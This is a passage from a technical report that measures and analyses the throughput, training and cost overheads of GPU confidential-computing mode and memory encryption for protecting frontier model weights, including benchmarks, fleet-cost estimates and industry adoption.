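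Blackwell also lets several customers share one server by dividing its GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines side by side on a B300 server, each with its own pair of GPUs. They note as a weakness that customers can't yet verify the host software that sets up the switches between the GPUs.

Encrypting NVLink also affects the all-reduce, the operation that sums partial results across GPUs. The usual method arranges N GPUs in a ring. Each GPU passes a piece of its data to the next, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. The finished sums then travel round the ring again. This takes 2N − 2 steps, or 14 for eight GPUs. NVIDIA's switches also support a faster method called multicast, in which the switch adds up the data and broadcasts the total. This takes two steps, and NVIDIA reports that it can be nearly three times as fast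 as a ring.

A switch has to read the data to add it up. Verma and Drean explain that Hopper's security model trusts the switch and Blackwell's doesn't, so CC mode disables multicast on Blackwell. Some GPU programs that use multicast for only part of their work then can't run at all, so the server uses slower ones.

### Speed of the encrypted links

Asad and Grunseid measured the links between four B200s with CC mode off and on.

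| Measurement | CC mode off | CC mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk copies by the GPU's copy engines | 9,170–18,471 GB/s | 8,070–16,411 GB/s | 11–12% less bandwidth |
| Bulk copies by the GPU's cores | 8,591–9,388 GB/s | 7,017–7,693 GB/s | 18% less bandwidth |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% less bandwidth |
| All-to-all exchange | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% less bandwidth |
| Small write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

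The paper lists a 10% loss for both the all-reduce and the all-to-all exchange, but the losses calculated from its reported speeds are 16% and 13%, as shown here.

Encryption can't explain all of this overhead, because CC mode also slows communication between H200s, whose links carry plaintext. Verma and Drean found that CC mode added 10–15 microseconds to each small exchange between B300s and 9–13 microseconds between H200s. Large transfers kept 89% of their speed on the B300s and 94% on the H200s. Verma and Drean attribute the fixed delay to set-up work in the GPU's firmware, which NVIDIA doesn't publish.

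Commands from the CPU also take longer when several Blackwell GPUs are used together. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per command with eight B200s, compared with 15.7 with one. Verma and Drean found that the overhead per command doubled when they went from one Blackwell GPU to several, but stayed about the same on Hopper. They could not explain the difference.

If the operator splits the example 70-billion-parameter model across eight B200s with tensor parallelism, every layer needs two all-reduces, so a pass through all 80 layers needs 160. In decode, each all-reduce carries only 16 KB for one request, so the fixed delay matters far more than the bandwidth. If protection added 10–15 microseconds to each all-reduce, a step would take 1.6–2.4 ms longer. Each GPU needs only 1.1 ms to read its share of the weights, so protection could more than double the time per token.

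Prefill depends more on bandwidth. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, each all-reduce covers 134 MB, and in a ring of eight, every GPU sends 1.75 times that amount. At NVLink's peak of 900 GB/s in each direction, all 160 all-reduces take 42 ms, while the arithmetic takes 32 ms. Losing 11% of the bandwidth to encryption adds 5 ms. With multicast, each GPU would send its data once and then broadcast an eighth of the result, which would take about 27 ms instead of 42. Losing multicast could therefore slow prefill three times as much as encryption does. Real servers run below these peak speeds and overlap some communication with arithmetic, so the example shows only the relative size of the two effects.

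### MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid tested a server that avoids most of these delays. It ran MiniMax-M2.7, an open mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters that uses 6 billion for each token, on a version of SGLang with fixes for CC mode. With eight-way tensor parallelism, 32 simultaneous requests, 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output, CC mode reduced throughput by 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another. Both figures compare the median of five runs with CC mode on to the median of five with it off. With four-way tensor parallelism, the loss was 1.5%.

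The performance loss was much larger for short answers. The table shows single runs with eight-way tensor parallelism. The last column is calculated from the throughput figures.

| Output tokens | Tokens per second, CC mode off | Tokens per second, CC mode on | Throughput loss | Added time per 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
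| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 2,048 | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 0.28 s |

The 1.1% in the last row is probably too low. Single runs vary by about two percentage points, and the same settings lost 4.8% in another set of single runs. In repeated runs, the loss was about 3%, or 0.7–0.9 seconds per 32 requests. CC mode therefore seems to add about 0.8 seconds per 32 requests, regardless of how long the answers are.

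That pattern suggests that the delay comes from prefill, which happens once per request. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to the encrypted all-reduces in prefill, and they note that the GPUs were busier in CC mode. However, a GPU also counts as busy while it waits for data from another GPU. The amount of encrypted data also looks too small to explain the delay. Even at the all-reduce speeds measured on four B200s, encryption would add only about 0.15 seconds to 32 prompts of this length in the 70-billion-parameter example. That model probably exchanges more data per token than MiniMax does.

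The delay also did not grow with longer prompts, even though they send more data. With 4,096 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, CC mode added 0.55 seconds per 32 requests, no more than with prompts a quarter as long. With 32,768 tokens of input and 16 simultaneous requests, Asad and Grunseid found no measurable loss. A fixed delay for each prompt fits these results better than one that grows with the amount of data. About 800 extra commands per prompt, at 31 microseconds each, would be enough to cause the delay, but the paper does not count the commands in prefill.

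The number of simultaneous requests mattered less. The loss was within noise for one and eight requests, 3.4% for 16, and 5.4% for both 64 and 128. The result for one request is the most informative because fixed delays between GPUs should slow the server most at that load. The server made the same exchanges between GPUs in both modes but was not measurably slower in CC mode. Good software can apparently avoid most of the 10–15 microseconds that CC mode added to each exchange in Verma and Drean's tests.

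### Kimi K2.6 on unmodified vLLM

Verma and Drean got very different results with Kimi K2.6, a large mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They ran it on eight B300s with eight-way tensor parallelism and a version of vLLM not adapted to CC mode.

| Load | Added time per token | Equivalent throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request, short prompt | 118% | 54% |
| 4 requests, short prompts | 99% | 50% |
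| 16 requests, long prompts | 69% | 41% |
| 32 requests, long prompts | 49% | 33% |

The throughput figures in the last column are calculated from the added time per token. Verma and Drean list the server as keeping 52% of its throughput with one request, but a 118% increase in time per token would leave about 46%, which is the figure in a second table in the same article.

The second table also compares four-way with eight-way splits. With one request, the loss was 41% on four GPUs and 54% on eight. With 128 requests, it was 27% on four and 32% on eight. A wider split leaves each GPU with less work between exchanges, so the same delay takes up a larger share of the step.

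Software is a more likely cause of the gap between Kimi and MiniMax than tensor parallelism, since both models were split eight ways across eight Blackwell GPUs. SGLang had a worker thread to copy tokens back to the CPU, and its all-reduces did not depend on multicast. The unmodified vLLM lacked this thread and may have lost its fastest GPU programs along with multicast. How much of the gap is due to software remains uncertain, because the models also differ and nobody has published a test of SGLang and vLLM on the same model with this many GPUs and full details of the settings.

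Workload explains part of the remaining difference. Both studies found larger losses with short requests than with long ones. But the Kimi tests with long prompts also used more simultaneous requests, so we can't tell from the table how much of the change came from prompt length and how much from concurrency.

### The reported 61% loss on Qwen3.5 397B

The highest published figure for a model of this size comes from an AI-generated gentic.news article, *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*. It states that losing multicast slowed Qwen3.5 397B by 61% in SGLang, and attributes this to a GitHub ticket that Verda posted and the research firm SemiAnalysis then publicised. Verda, a cloud company, rents out confidential B200 and B300 servers, so it could have run such a test. But the article doesn't link to the ticket or give the batch size, the software version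 or the measure that changed by 61%.

Later tests of the same model contradict the article's claim that no software update could fix the problem. NVIDIA ran the model on a B300 server with patched SGLang and found losses of 2.0–7.5% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 1.0–3.6% for prompts of 8,192 tokens, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. The loss averaged about 5% for the shorter prompts, so the 98% of normal performance in the headline of NVIDIA's article is close to the best case. One of the patches let a fast all-reduce program run in CC mode by using ordinary GPU memory instead of the multicast memory it had required.

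NVIDIA's test may still understate the effect of losing multicast. Its unprotected server ran without a setting called symmetric memory, which SGLang needs for some multicast operations. If Verda compared CC mode with a server that used multicast fully, some of the 61% could be a real loss that NVIDIA's test didn't measure. A fair test would compare patched SGLang in CC mode with the fastest available settings with CC mode off.

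### Choosing how to split the model

Tensor parallelism needs frequent all-reduces, but there are other ways to divide the work among GPUs. With data parallelism, each GPU handles different requests. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its selected experts. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers, so data crosses between GPUs only between groups.

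Asad and Grunseid recommend data and expert parallelism for long prompts, based on tests of two models with 32 simultaneous requests and 256 tokens of output. MiniMax ran on four GPUs with two-way tensor parallelism in its attention layers, and Qwen3.5 397B ran on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism in those layers.

| Input tokens | Loss for MiniMax, with tensor parallelism | Loss for Qwen, without it |
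|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The trends run in opposite directions, which is consistent with the recommendation. For Qwen, CC mode added between 0.5 and 1.2 seconds per 32 requests at every prompt length. For MiniMax, the added time rose from 0.7 to 3.1 seconds, which suggests that the amount of data sent between GPUs affected the overhead.

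But the two tests also used different models, number formats and numbers of GPUs, and in the other test MiniMax had no measurable loss at 32,768 tokens, despite eight-way tensor parallelism. That server used overlapped scheduling, made wider use of CUDA graphs and produced eight times as much output per request. So tensor parallelism doesn't always cause a large slowdown on long prompts in CC mode. Expert parallelism has a different weakness, because it sends many small pieces of data, and small writes took almost four times as long.

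The evidence for splitting a model across fewer GPUs is stronger. With 32 requests, MiniMax on four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens per second as on eight. At the measured speed, two copies on four GPUs each would together produce about 4,840 tokens per second in CC mode for 64 requests, compared with 3,943 for a single copy on all eight. That 23% gain is larger than the loss from CC mode. Only models that fit on fewer GPUs can benefit, and two copies of the weights leave less memory for the KV cache.

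### Training on eight GPUs

Training exchanges much more data between GPUs than decode does, but it also does far more arithmetic. The table gives results from Asad and Grunseid, who trained two in-house models, and from Verma and Drean, who fine-tuned existing open models. LoRA is a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The last two columns express the same slowdown in different ways.

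| Study | GPUs | Model and method | Added step time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Dense, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13% | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same model, 8-bit | 24% | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Mixture of experts, 43 billion parameters | 11% | 10% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 22% | 18% |
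| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% | 32% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 27% | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% | 30% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute all the overhead they measured to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. For the dense model in 16-bit, CC mode lengthened each step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. At the measured all-reduce speeds, communication would have to take about 10 of the original 13.95 seconds to account for the whole increase. That is possible, because the GPUs reached only about 28% of their peak arithmetic speed. If they are right, a run that spent less of its time on communication should lose less in CC mode.

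The 8-bit result fits this account less well. The 8-bit step was longer even without CC mode, at 14.5 seconds, and CC mode added 3.5 seconds to it instead of 1.85. This contradicts Asad and Grunseid's explanation that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so that communication takes up more of it. The 8-bit set-up was evidently poorly tuned, so the 24% slowdown is weak evidence about 8-bit training in general.

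Verma and Drean point to delays in launching GPU operations and coordinating each step as the cause of their higher losses. Encrypted links can't explain these losses either. The H200s they tested sent plaintext over NVLink and still lost 18–32%, while a job that only sent bulk data between B200s would lose at most about 18%. LoRA loses more speed because it does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same coordination. Each of their figures uses the median speed from one run per mode, in most cases over roughly 80–100 steps.

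Large-scale pretraining is more like Asad and Grunseid's runs, which used Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large models. Their 10–12% range is therefore more relevant to a frontier developer, but only for work done inside one server.

### An emulation with slowdowns of up to 42 times

An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports far worse results. With four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long in CC mode on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. With eight GPUs, they took 16 times as long on average and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2 XL.

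These measurements come from an emulation, because no driver for NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode was available. Lee and colleagues wrote programs to encrypt, decrypt and check data on the GPU's general-purpose cores. On one H100, training times for the language models under the emulation and under real CC mode agreed to within 1.3% on average. But a single GPU sends nothing over NVLink, so this comparison couldn't show whether the emulation was realistic for links between GPUs. Hopper's multi-GPU mode doesn't encrypt those links, and Blackwell encrypts them with dedicated circuits.

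The choice of workload also magnified the slowdown. In the data-parallel training they tested, each GPU keeps a full copy of the model and works on different examples, and the GPUs then average their gradients with all-reduces. GPT-2 XL didn't leave enough memory for more than one example per GPU, so each step had little arithmetic to set against 142 all-reduces. With n GPUs and k all-reduces, Lee and colleagues count the encryption and authentication operations as

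4 × k × (n − 1)

which gives 1,704 per step for GPT-2 XL on four GPUs.

Raising a limit on the size of each all-reduce allowed data to be sent in fewer, larger transfers, cutting their number from 145 to 9. Lee and colleagues report that this made protected training on four GPUs 7.31 times as fast, leaving it 3.03 times slower than unprotected training. These figures are inconsistent, since dividing the original 41.6-fold slowdown by 7.31 gives 5.7. When two GPUs each stored part of the model instead, protection added only 21% to the step time.

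The study is useful mainly as a warning that encrypting the links in software rather than in dedicated circuits could make training impractical, especially if data is sent in small pieces. The 10–32% losses on real hardware are a much better guide to CC mode's overhead.

### Training and serving across several servers

Frontier training runs use thousands of GPUs in many servers. Outside CC mode, a network card can read and write GPU memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that CC mode blocks it. Data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the receiving GPU, with encryption in software at both ends. They did not measure how much this slows training, and neither did Yin and Wang or Verma and Drean. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck.

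A rough calculation supports that expectation. Suppose many eight-GPU servers train the 70-billion-parameter model, with each server holding one full copy. At 16 bits per gradient, each GPU handles 17.5 GB of gradients and sends about 35 GB per step to average them with the other servers. A 400 Gbit/s network card per GPU can send that in 0.7 seconds. The encrypted path through the CPU would take 3.5 seconds at the 10 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured. At the 3.5 GB/s they measured from CPU to GPU in another test, it would take 10 seconds.

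The effect on training speed depends on how much of the transfer can overlap with arithmetic. In the earlier example, the arithmetic for a step on 4 million tokens takes 750 seconds on one B200. Spread over 128 GPUs, it takes 5.9 seconds, so a 3.5-second transfer can finish in that time. Over 1,024 GPUs, it takes 0.73 seconds, and the transfer would make each step almost five times as long. Larger batches would help because they add arithmetic without making the gradients larger. A developer could also average gradients less often, but that changes the training method.

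Serving across several machines faces the same obstacle. Many large deployments run prefill on one set of GPUs and decode on another, so they must send each request's KV cache over the network. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter example, the cache is 1.34 GB. Sending it from one GPU takes about 27 ms over a 400 Gbit/s network card and 134 ms over the encrypted path. Prefill for that prompt takes at least 255 ms on one GPU, so the encrypted path could in principle send caches as fast as prefill produces them. A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic for each token, which leaves less time for the transfer. The copies would also compete with the small exchanges that schedule each decode step, as cache copies did when Yin and Wang restored caches from CPU memory. Asad and Grunseid describe splitting prefill and decode under CC mode as a harder integration problem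 but give no timings.

An operator who avoided these techniques would lose a lot of performance. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* (2025), separating prefill from decode helped a rack-scale Blackwell system deliver nearly 50% more performance per GPU on Llama 3.1 405B than an eight-GPU server with conventional serving. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* found that peak throughput per GPU was 3.1 times as high in a 72-GPU rack as in a single eight-GPU server. Both tests ran without CC mode. If CC mode confined a developer to single servers, the resulting loss could be far larger than the few per cent measured within a single server.

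### Direct device assignment and Rubin

TDISP, the standard for a direct encrypted link, should remove the detour through the CPU. The virtual machine would check the GPU's identity and then let it read private memory. If the network card also supported TDISP, it could exchange data with the GPU directly, as it does outside CC mode.

These benefits are still expectations. Asad and Grunseid call TDISP a direction, not a measured result, Yin and Wang leave it to future work, and Verma and Drean's systems didn't use it. TDISP would also leave the links between GPUs unchanged. Multicast on Blackwell would stay off because the switches would still be outside the trust boundary.

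Rubin is meant to combine both kinds of protection. NVIDIA lists TEE-I/O, another name for this direct, encrypted connection, among the GPU's features. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, making it the first system to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. NVLink carries 3.6 TB/s per GPU, twice the rate on Blackwell, and the connection between CPU and GPU carries 1.8 TB/s.

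A protected rack would let 72 GPUs work together without sending data through the slow path that CC mode imposes between Blackwell servers. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s over NVLink between two confidential B300s, about 45 times the speed of the encrypted link to the CPU. Prefill and decode could run on different GPUs in one rack, and a large mixture-of-experts model could spread its experts over all 72. The delay for small writes would then matter more than the loss of multicast, because multicast does little for the exchanges that expert parallelism needs.

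NVIDIA and VentureBeat describe Rubin without giving speeds with protection turned on or saying whether its switches can sum data in confidential mode. If the switches can't, an all-reduce in a ring of 72 GPUs would take 142 steps instead of two, so operators would have a strong reason to keep tensor parallelism within small groups. Training runs that span many racks would still depend on whether the network cards also support TDISP.

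## What the overhead would cost a frontier developer, and who has accepted it

If protection reduces a server's throughput by a fraction x, the operator needs 1/(1 − x) times as many machines to produce the same output. A 3% loss requires 3% more machines, a 13% loss requires 15% more, and a 30% loss requires 43% more. Several companies now serve language models in CC mode, so they evidently accept some loss, but few have published how much.

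### Extra machines for serving

The table applies the formula to a fleet of 100,000 B300 GPUs that serves users at full load. Each GPU draws 1,100 W, the power limit in NVIDIA's B300 tests. The assumed price is $50,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, network and building, and the costs scale in proportion to this price.

| Throughput loss | Basis | Extra GPUs | Extra cost | Extra GPU power |
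|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Protected HBM, 8-byte tags on 512-byte blocks (calculated) | 1,600 | $80 million | 1.7 MW |
| 3% | CC mode, patched SGLang on eight B200s | 3,100 | $155 million | 3.4 MW |
| 11.1% | Protected HBM, 8-byte tags on 64-byte blocks (calculated) | 12,500 | $625 million | 14 MW |
| 13% | CC mode, dense model in default vLLM on a B300 | 14,900 | $750 million | 16 MW |
| 30% | CC mode, top of Verma and Drean's planning range for Blackwell | 42,900 | $2.1 billion | 47 MW |

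If decode is fully memory-bound, protecting HBM increases the number of machines needed by the same percentage as it increases memory traffic. Tags on 64-byte blocks require more GPUs than this if the KV cache already fills the memory, because each GPU can hold fewer requests. In the earlier example, the increase is 22% instead of 12.5%. A developer that wanted both CC mode and protected HBM would need about 4.7% more GPUs with the two lowest-overhead options in the table.

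The last row's figure of 42,900 extra GPUs may be too high. Verma and Drean suggest planning for an overhead of about 14% on Hopper and 25–30% on Blackwell when servers are saturated, but they don't say whether these are throughput losses or increases in the time per token. If the 30% is added time, the developer needs 30,000 extra GPUs.

The power column probably overstates the increase for CC mode, because the GPUs spend more time waiting. In Asad and Grunseid's test of unmodified SGLang with 64 requests, restoring the original output would take 64% more GPUs but only about 29% more GPU power. With protected HBM, the GPUs stay busy and the encryption circuits also draw power. The earlier estimate of 48–124 W per GPU for encryption and authentication comes to 5–12 MW across this fleet if the memory runs at its peak rate. At a site short of electricity, the power these circuits draw might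 be a bigger burden than the 1.5% loss of throughput.

A developer can't always buy the missing capacity. A data centre that already uses all the electricity its grid connection can supply can't draw another 47 MW, and Petrie and Aarne describe the supply chain for accelerators as highly concentrated. A developer that can't get more chips or power has to serve fewer requests or take GPUs away from research. But a fleet with idle capacity can absorb a small loss without new machines, except at the busiest times of day.

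### Longer training runs

In training, a developer can accept a delay instead of buying more machines. A 90-day run would take 100–102 days at the 10–12% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured on eight B200s, and 110–114 days at the 18–21% loss that Verma and Drean measured for full fine-tuning. A $500 million run, one of VentureBeat's examples of what is at stake, would cost $56–68 million more at the 10–12% loss if cost rises in proportion to GPU time. The cost of reaching the market ten days late is harder to estimate and could be larger.

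Protected HBM should delay training less. The 4.7% slowdown that *MGX* reported in simulations of small, old models would extend the run to 94 days.

These figures hold only within one server. In the earlier example of 1,024 GPUs spread across many servers, each step took almost five times as long, which would extend a 90-day training run to more than a year. Adding machines wouldn't fix that, so large-scale training in CC mode needs better networking first.

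### Overheads that operators already accept

Some existing overheads are as large as the smaller losses in the table. Running Llama 2 in an ordinary virtual machine slowed it by 1.8–5.4% in the CPU tests by Chrapek and colleagues, a loss cloud customers routinely accept. Error correction adds a ninth chip to server memory modules and, according to NVIDIA's programming guide, reduces effective bandwidth by about 20% on GPUs with GDDR memory.

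However, error correction benefits the operator by preventing faults that could ruin a calculation, whereas encryption has no visible benefit unless someone attacks. Some customers also pay to avoid the overhead of virtual machines. Lambda, which rents out GPUs, sells "bare-metal" instances that give customers direct access to the hardware, without a virtualisation layer.

The gain in memory bandwidth between GPU generations is far larger than the calculated overhead of tags. Bandwidth rises from about 8 TB/s on Blackwell to about 22 TB/s on Rubin, or 2.75 times. If tags added 12.5% to Rubin's memory traffic, 19.6 TB/s would remain for data, still 2.4 times Blackwell's bandwidth. AMD's newest GPU shows a similar increase. ServeTheHome lists the MI455X at 23.3 TB/s, 2.9 times the MI355X's bandwidth. A developer could therefore add memory protection during an upgrade and still see a large gain,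 but it would fall behind a competitor that used the same chips without protection.

Faster memory doesn't shorten the fixed delays in CC mode. Yin and Wang measured 0.36 ms of delay per step. If that stayed the same on Rubin while the rest of the step shrank from 8.75 to 3.2 ms, the 70-billion-parameter example would lose about 10% of its throughput instead of 4%.

VentureBeat cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold per year since 2016. A 12% loss of training throughput would raise the cost of a training run by about 14%, which is less than two months of growth at that rate. Developers have already chosen to pay for much larger increases, but those bought better models, and developers may be less willing to pay the same amount for security.

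### Companies that run models in CC mode

Apple has the largest announced deployment. It moved some of its AI service from its own data centres and chips to NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, 2026). These GPUs handle the most demanding requests, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say the system uses Blackwell GPUs in CC mode and Intel CPUs with TDX. Apple calls the system "capable of operating at global scale", but neither publication gives the number of GPUs or the overhead.

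Apple supplements CC mode with other protections. It publishes the software for inspection and keeps a permanent record of every machine in the fleet, so that an attacker can't easily introduce altered hardware. For the components that could do the most damage if compromised, it bases its software checks on chips from at least two independent suppliers. These measures don't slow the model's calculations, and they reduce some risks that encryption doesn't remove.

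Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, offers CC mode to businesses that want a dedicated copy of its models. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the service launched in September at no extra charge. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, written during the beta test, calls the effect on speed "modest" and attributes most of it to encrypting data between the CPU and GPU. The unchanged price suggests that Cohere considers the slowdown acceptable, but the size of the slowdown can't be inferred from it. Because each customer has a dedicated deployment, customers could also bear part of the slowdown by getting less capacity for the same price.

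NVIDIA now markets CC mode directly to frontier developers. On 21 October 2026 it launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets them run models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, according to the news item *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). NVIDIA says the AI lab operates and verifies the environment itself, and the hardware's owner stays outside the trust boundary. Cohere plans to use it, and Google Cloud is extending support to its instances with GB300 NVL72 racks. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support NVIDIA's confidential computing. Support for 72-GPU Blackwell racks should ease the eight-GPU limit, but the announcement includes no speed figures.

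Developers who put their weights on someone else's premises have an obvious reason to want this protection. NVIDIA lists a project in which Dell and SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' premises. In NVIDIA's reference design for such deployments, the weights arrive encrypted. The server must prove which hardware and software it is running, a process called attestation, before a separate key service releases the decryption key. Frontier developers face a milder form of this problem in the cloud. Lambda notes that it is rarely the only infrastructure provider for customers that large, so staff at several companies may be able to reach machines that hold the same weights.

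Almost all of this adoption is for inference. A small exception is Verma and Drean's work with Workshop Labs on further training of Kimi K2 Thinking, an existing open model. They also worked with Meta on serving Llama. The announcements above don't mention OpenAI or Anthropic as users, and none of them describes training a frontier model from scratch in CC mode.

A survey by IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, found that 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were running pilots, according to VentureBeat. Those figures include CPU-only systems, so they are weak evidence of how widely it is used for language models on GPUs.

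### Data-centre GPUs and encrypted HBM

None of these deployments shows that anyone has accepted the overhead of encrypting HBM. Cohere states that CC mode doesn't affect HBM bandwidth, as one would expect if HBM holds plaintext. But Cohere's director of serving inference told Kerner that data remains protected "in memory". These statements can both be true if the hardware encrypts the CPU's memory and only blocks access to the GPU's. NVIDIA's account of the Apple deployment lists encrypted communication paths among the main features but doesn't mention encrypted HBM.

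AMD's position looks similar. It advertises secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and "hardware-based protections" for its MI400 series. The product page gives the capacity and bandwidth of the HBM4 but lists no encryption for it. This is weak evidence that the chips lack HBM4 encryption, because marketing material can leave out features. In its material on confidential AI, AMD describes extending protection from the CPU to accelerators, storage and networks as a key challenge that needs a shared protocol. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own accelerators, which may differ.

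The main argument for leaving HBM in plaintext is still that it is difficult to attack. Yang and Jog say NVIDIA considers such an attack hypothetical. Cohere lists attacks that need "deep physical access" among the risks its service doesn't remove.

This reasoning has a weakness. Verma and Drean write that confidential computing assumes an attacker can read and write any data outside the die, so the chip must encrypt everything that leaves it. By that rule NVIDIA would have to encrypt HBM, but it apparently doesn't, so the security of the weights depends on how hard it is to tap the connections inside the package. Relying on that difficulty may be reasonable against a dishonest technician, but it is less convincing against a government that can take a GPU to a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA didn't claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering.

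### How much overhead is acceptable

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess how much extra cost developers would tolerate for hardware that proves how they use their chips. They put the threshold for a significant burden at a 1–2% cost increase in typical conditions, 5% if regulation requires the hardware, and 20% if senior decision-makers support it.

If costs rise in proportion to the number of machines and the same thresholds apply to encryption, tags on 512-byte blocks of HBM would be acceptable in typical conditions, before counting the power for encryption. Serving with patched software would need regulatory pressure. Training inside one server, at 11–14% more machines, would need support from top leadership, as would tags on 64-byte blocks. A 30% loss would exceed every threshold. The thresholds aren't based on a survey of developers, so they are most useful for showing how much acceptability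 depends on the software and the size of the tag blocks.

NVIDIA holds that customers don't face such a choice. It advertises "near-native performance" and "no code changes", though it adds on the same page that results depend on the workload and configuration. Its own benchmark relied on patches to two programs, SGLang and FlashInfer. A customer whose supplier has already installed these patches may have nothing to change. Verma and Drean, who measured performance losses of a third or more with default vLLM, argue that having to adapt serving software departs from NVIDIA's promise.

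Their complaint is more about the software than the overhead of protection itself. Tinfoil serves all its models in CC mode, and Verma and Drean call the result "surprisingly performant given the benefits". Their changes to vLLM reduced the overhead for Gemma by 40% in some experiments. But Tinfoil sells privacy, so we can't infer from its acceptance of the overhead what a company competing mainly on price or speed would do.

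VentureBeat argues that hardware encryption transforms the economics of protecting a training run worth $50 million or $500 million, but it doesn't compare the cost of protection with the risk. In the fleet example, a 3% performance loss costs $155 million, or 31% of a $500 million run. If a theft cost the developer only the $500 million it spent on training, protection would have to cut the chance of theft over the fleet's lifetime by 31 percentage points to pay for itself. If a theft cost $5 billion in lost business, a cut of about 3 points would be enough. The developer's accounts don't include harm to other people, so a government might reasonably require protection that a developer wouldn't buy voluntarily.

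Petrie and Aarne discuss another way to protect the hardware, a sealed enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the accelerator when someone breaks in. It could surround one chip, a circuit board, a tray of accelerators or a whole rack. If it surrounds only the chip, data leaving the chip needs to be encrypted. A larger enclosure could let data stay in plaintext in memory and on some of the links, which would avoid the extra memory traffic, but it would have to let out a lot of heat and still allow repairs. The certified products they mention, from IBM and Private Machines, weren't designed for AI accelerators.

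### Obstacles other than speed

CC mode makes some research tools much slower. Verma and Drean found that launching each GPU operation separately, instead of using CUDA graphs, added 25–35 percentage points to the decode overhead in vLLM. In one of their earlier tests, the server had to launch operations separately to support interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations. A developer could run such research on unprotected GPUs, but then the weights would have to leave the protected environment. The limits on profilers and timers give developers another reason to use unprotected GPUs.

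Attestation also adds work. In the IDC survey, 84% of respondents had difficulty with it and 75% reported a lack of skilled staff. Cohere says that any change to the model, software or configuration alters the measurements the hardware reports, so the company must register new approved values through its build process. A research team that changes its code many times a day would need to automate this. Attestation should have little effect on speed, since NVIDIA describes it as typically a one-time step at start-up.

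Networking in confidential computing (CC) mode may improve before HBM encryption arrives. CC mode blocks network cards from reading GPU memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne suggest NVIDIA might have to change this anyway to make confidential computing efficient across servers. Verma and Drean expect new drivers to handle some of the problems that now require fixes in serving programs.

Memory encryption has to be part of the chip's design, so developers can't add it efficiently to GPUs they already own. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading accelerators would take 1–4 years once manufacturers began work. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7–3.9 years. If encryption circuits followed the same schedule, protected chips would take 3.7–7.9 years to replace unprotected ones. Companies that already sell memory encryption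 circuits could shorten the design work, but developers would keep using their existing GPUs for just as long.
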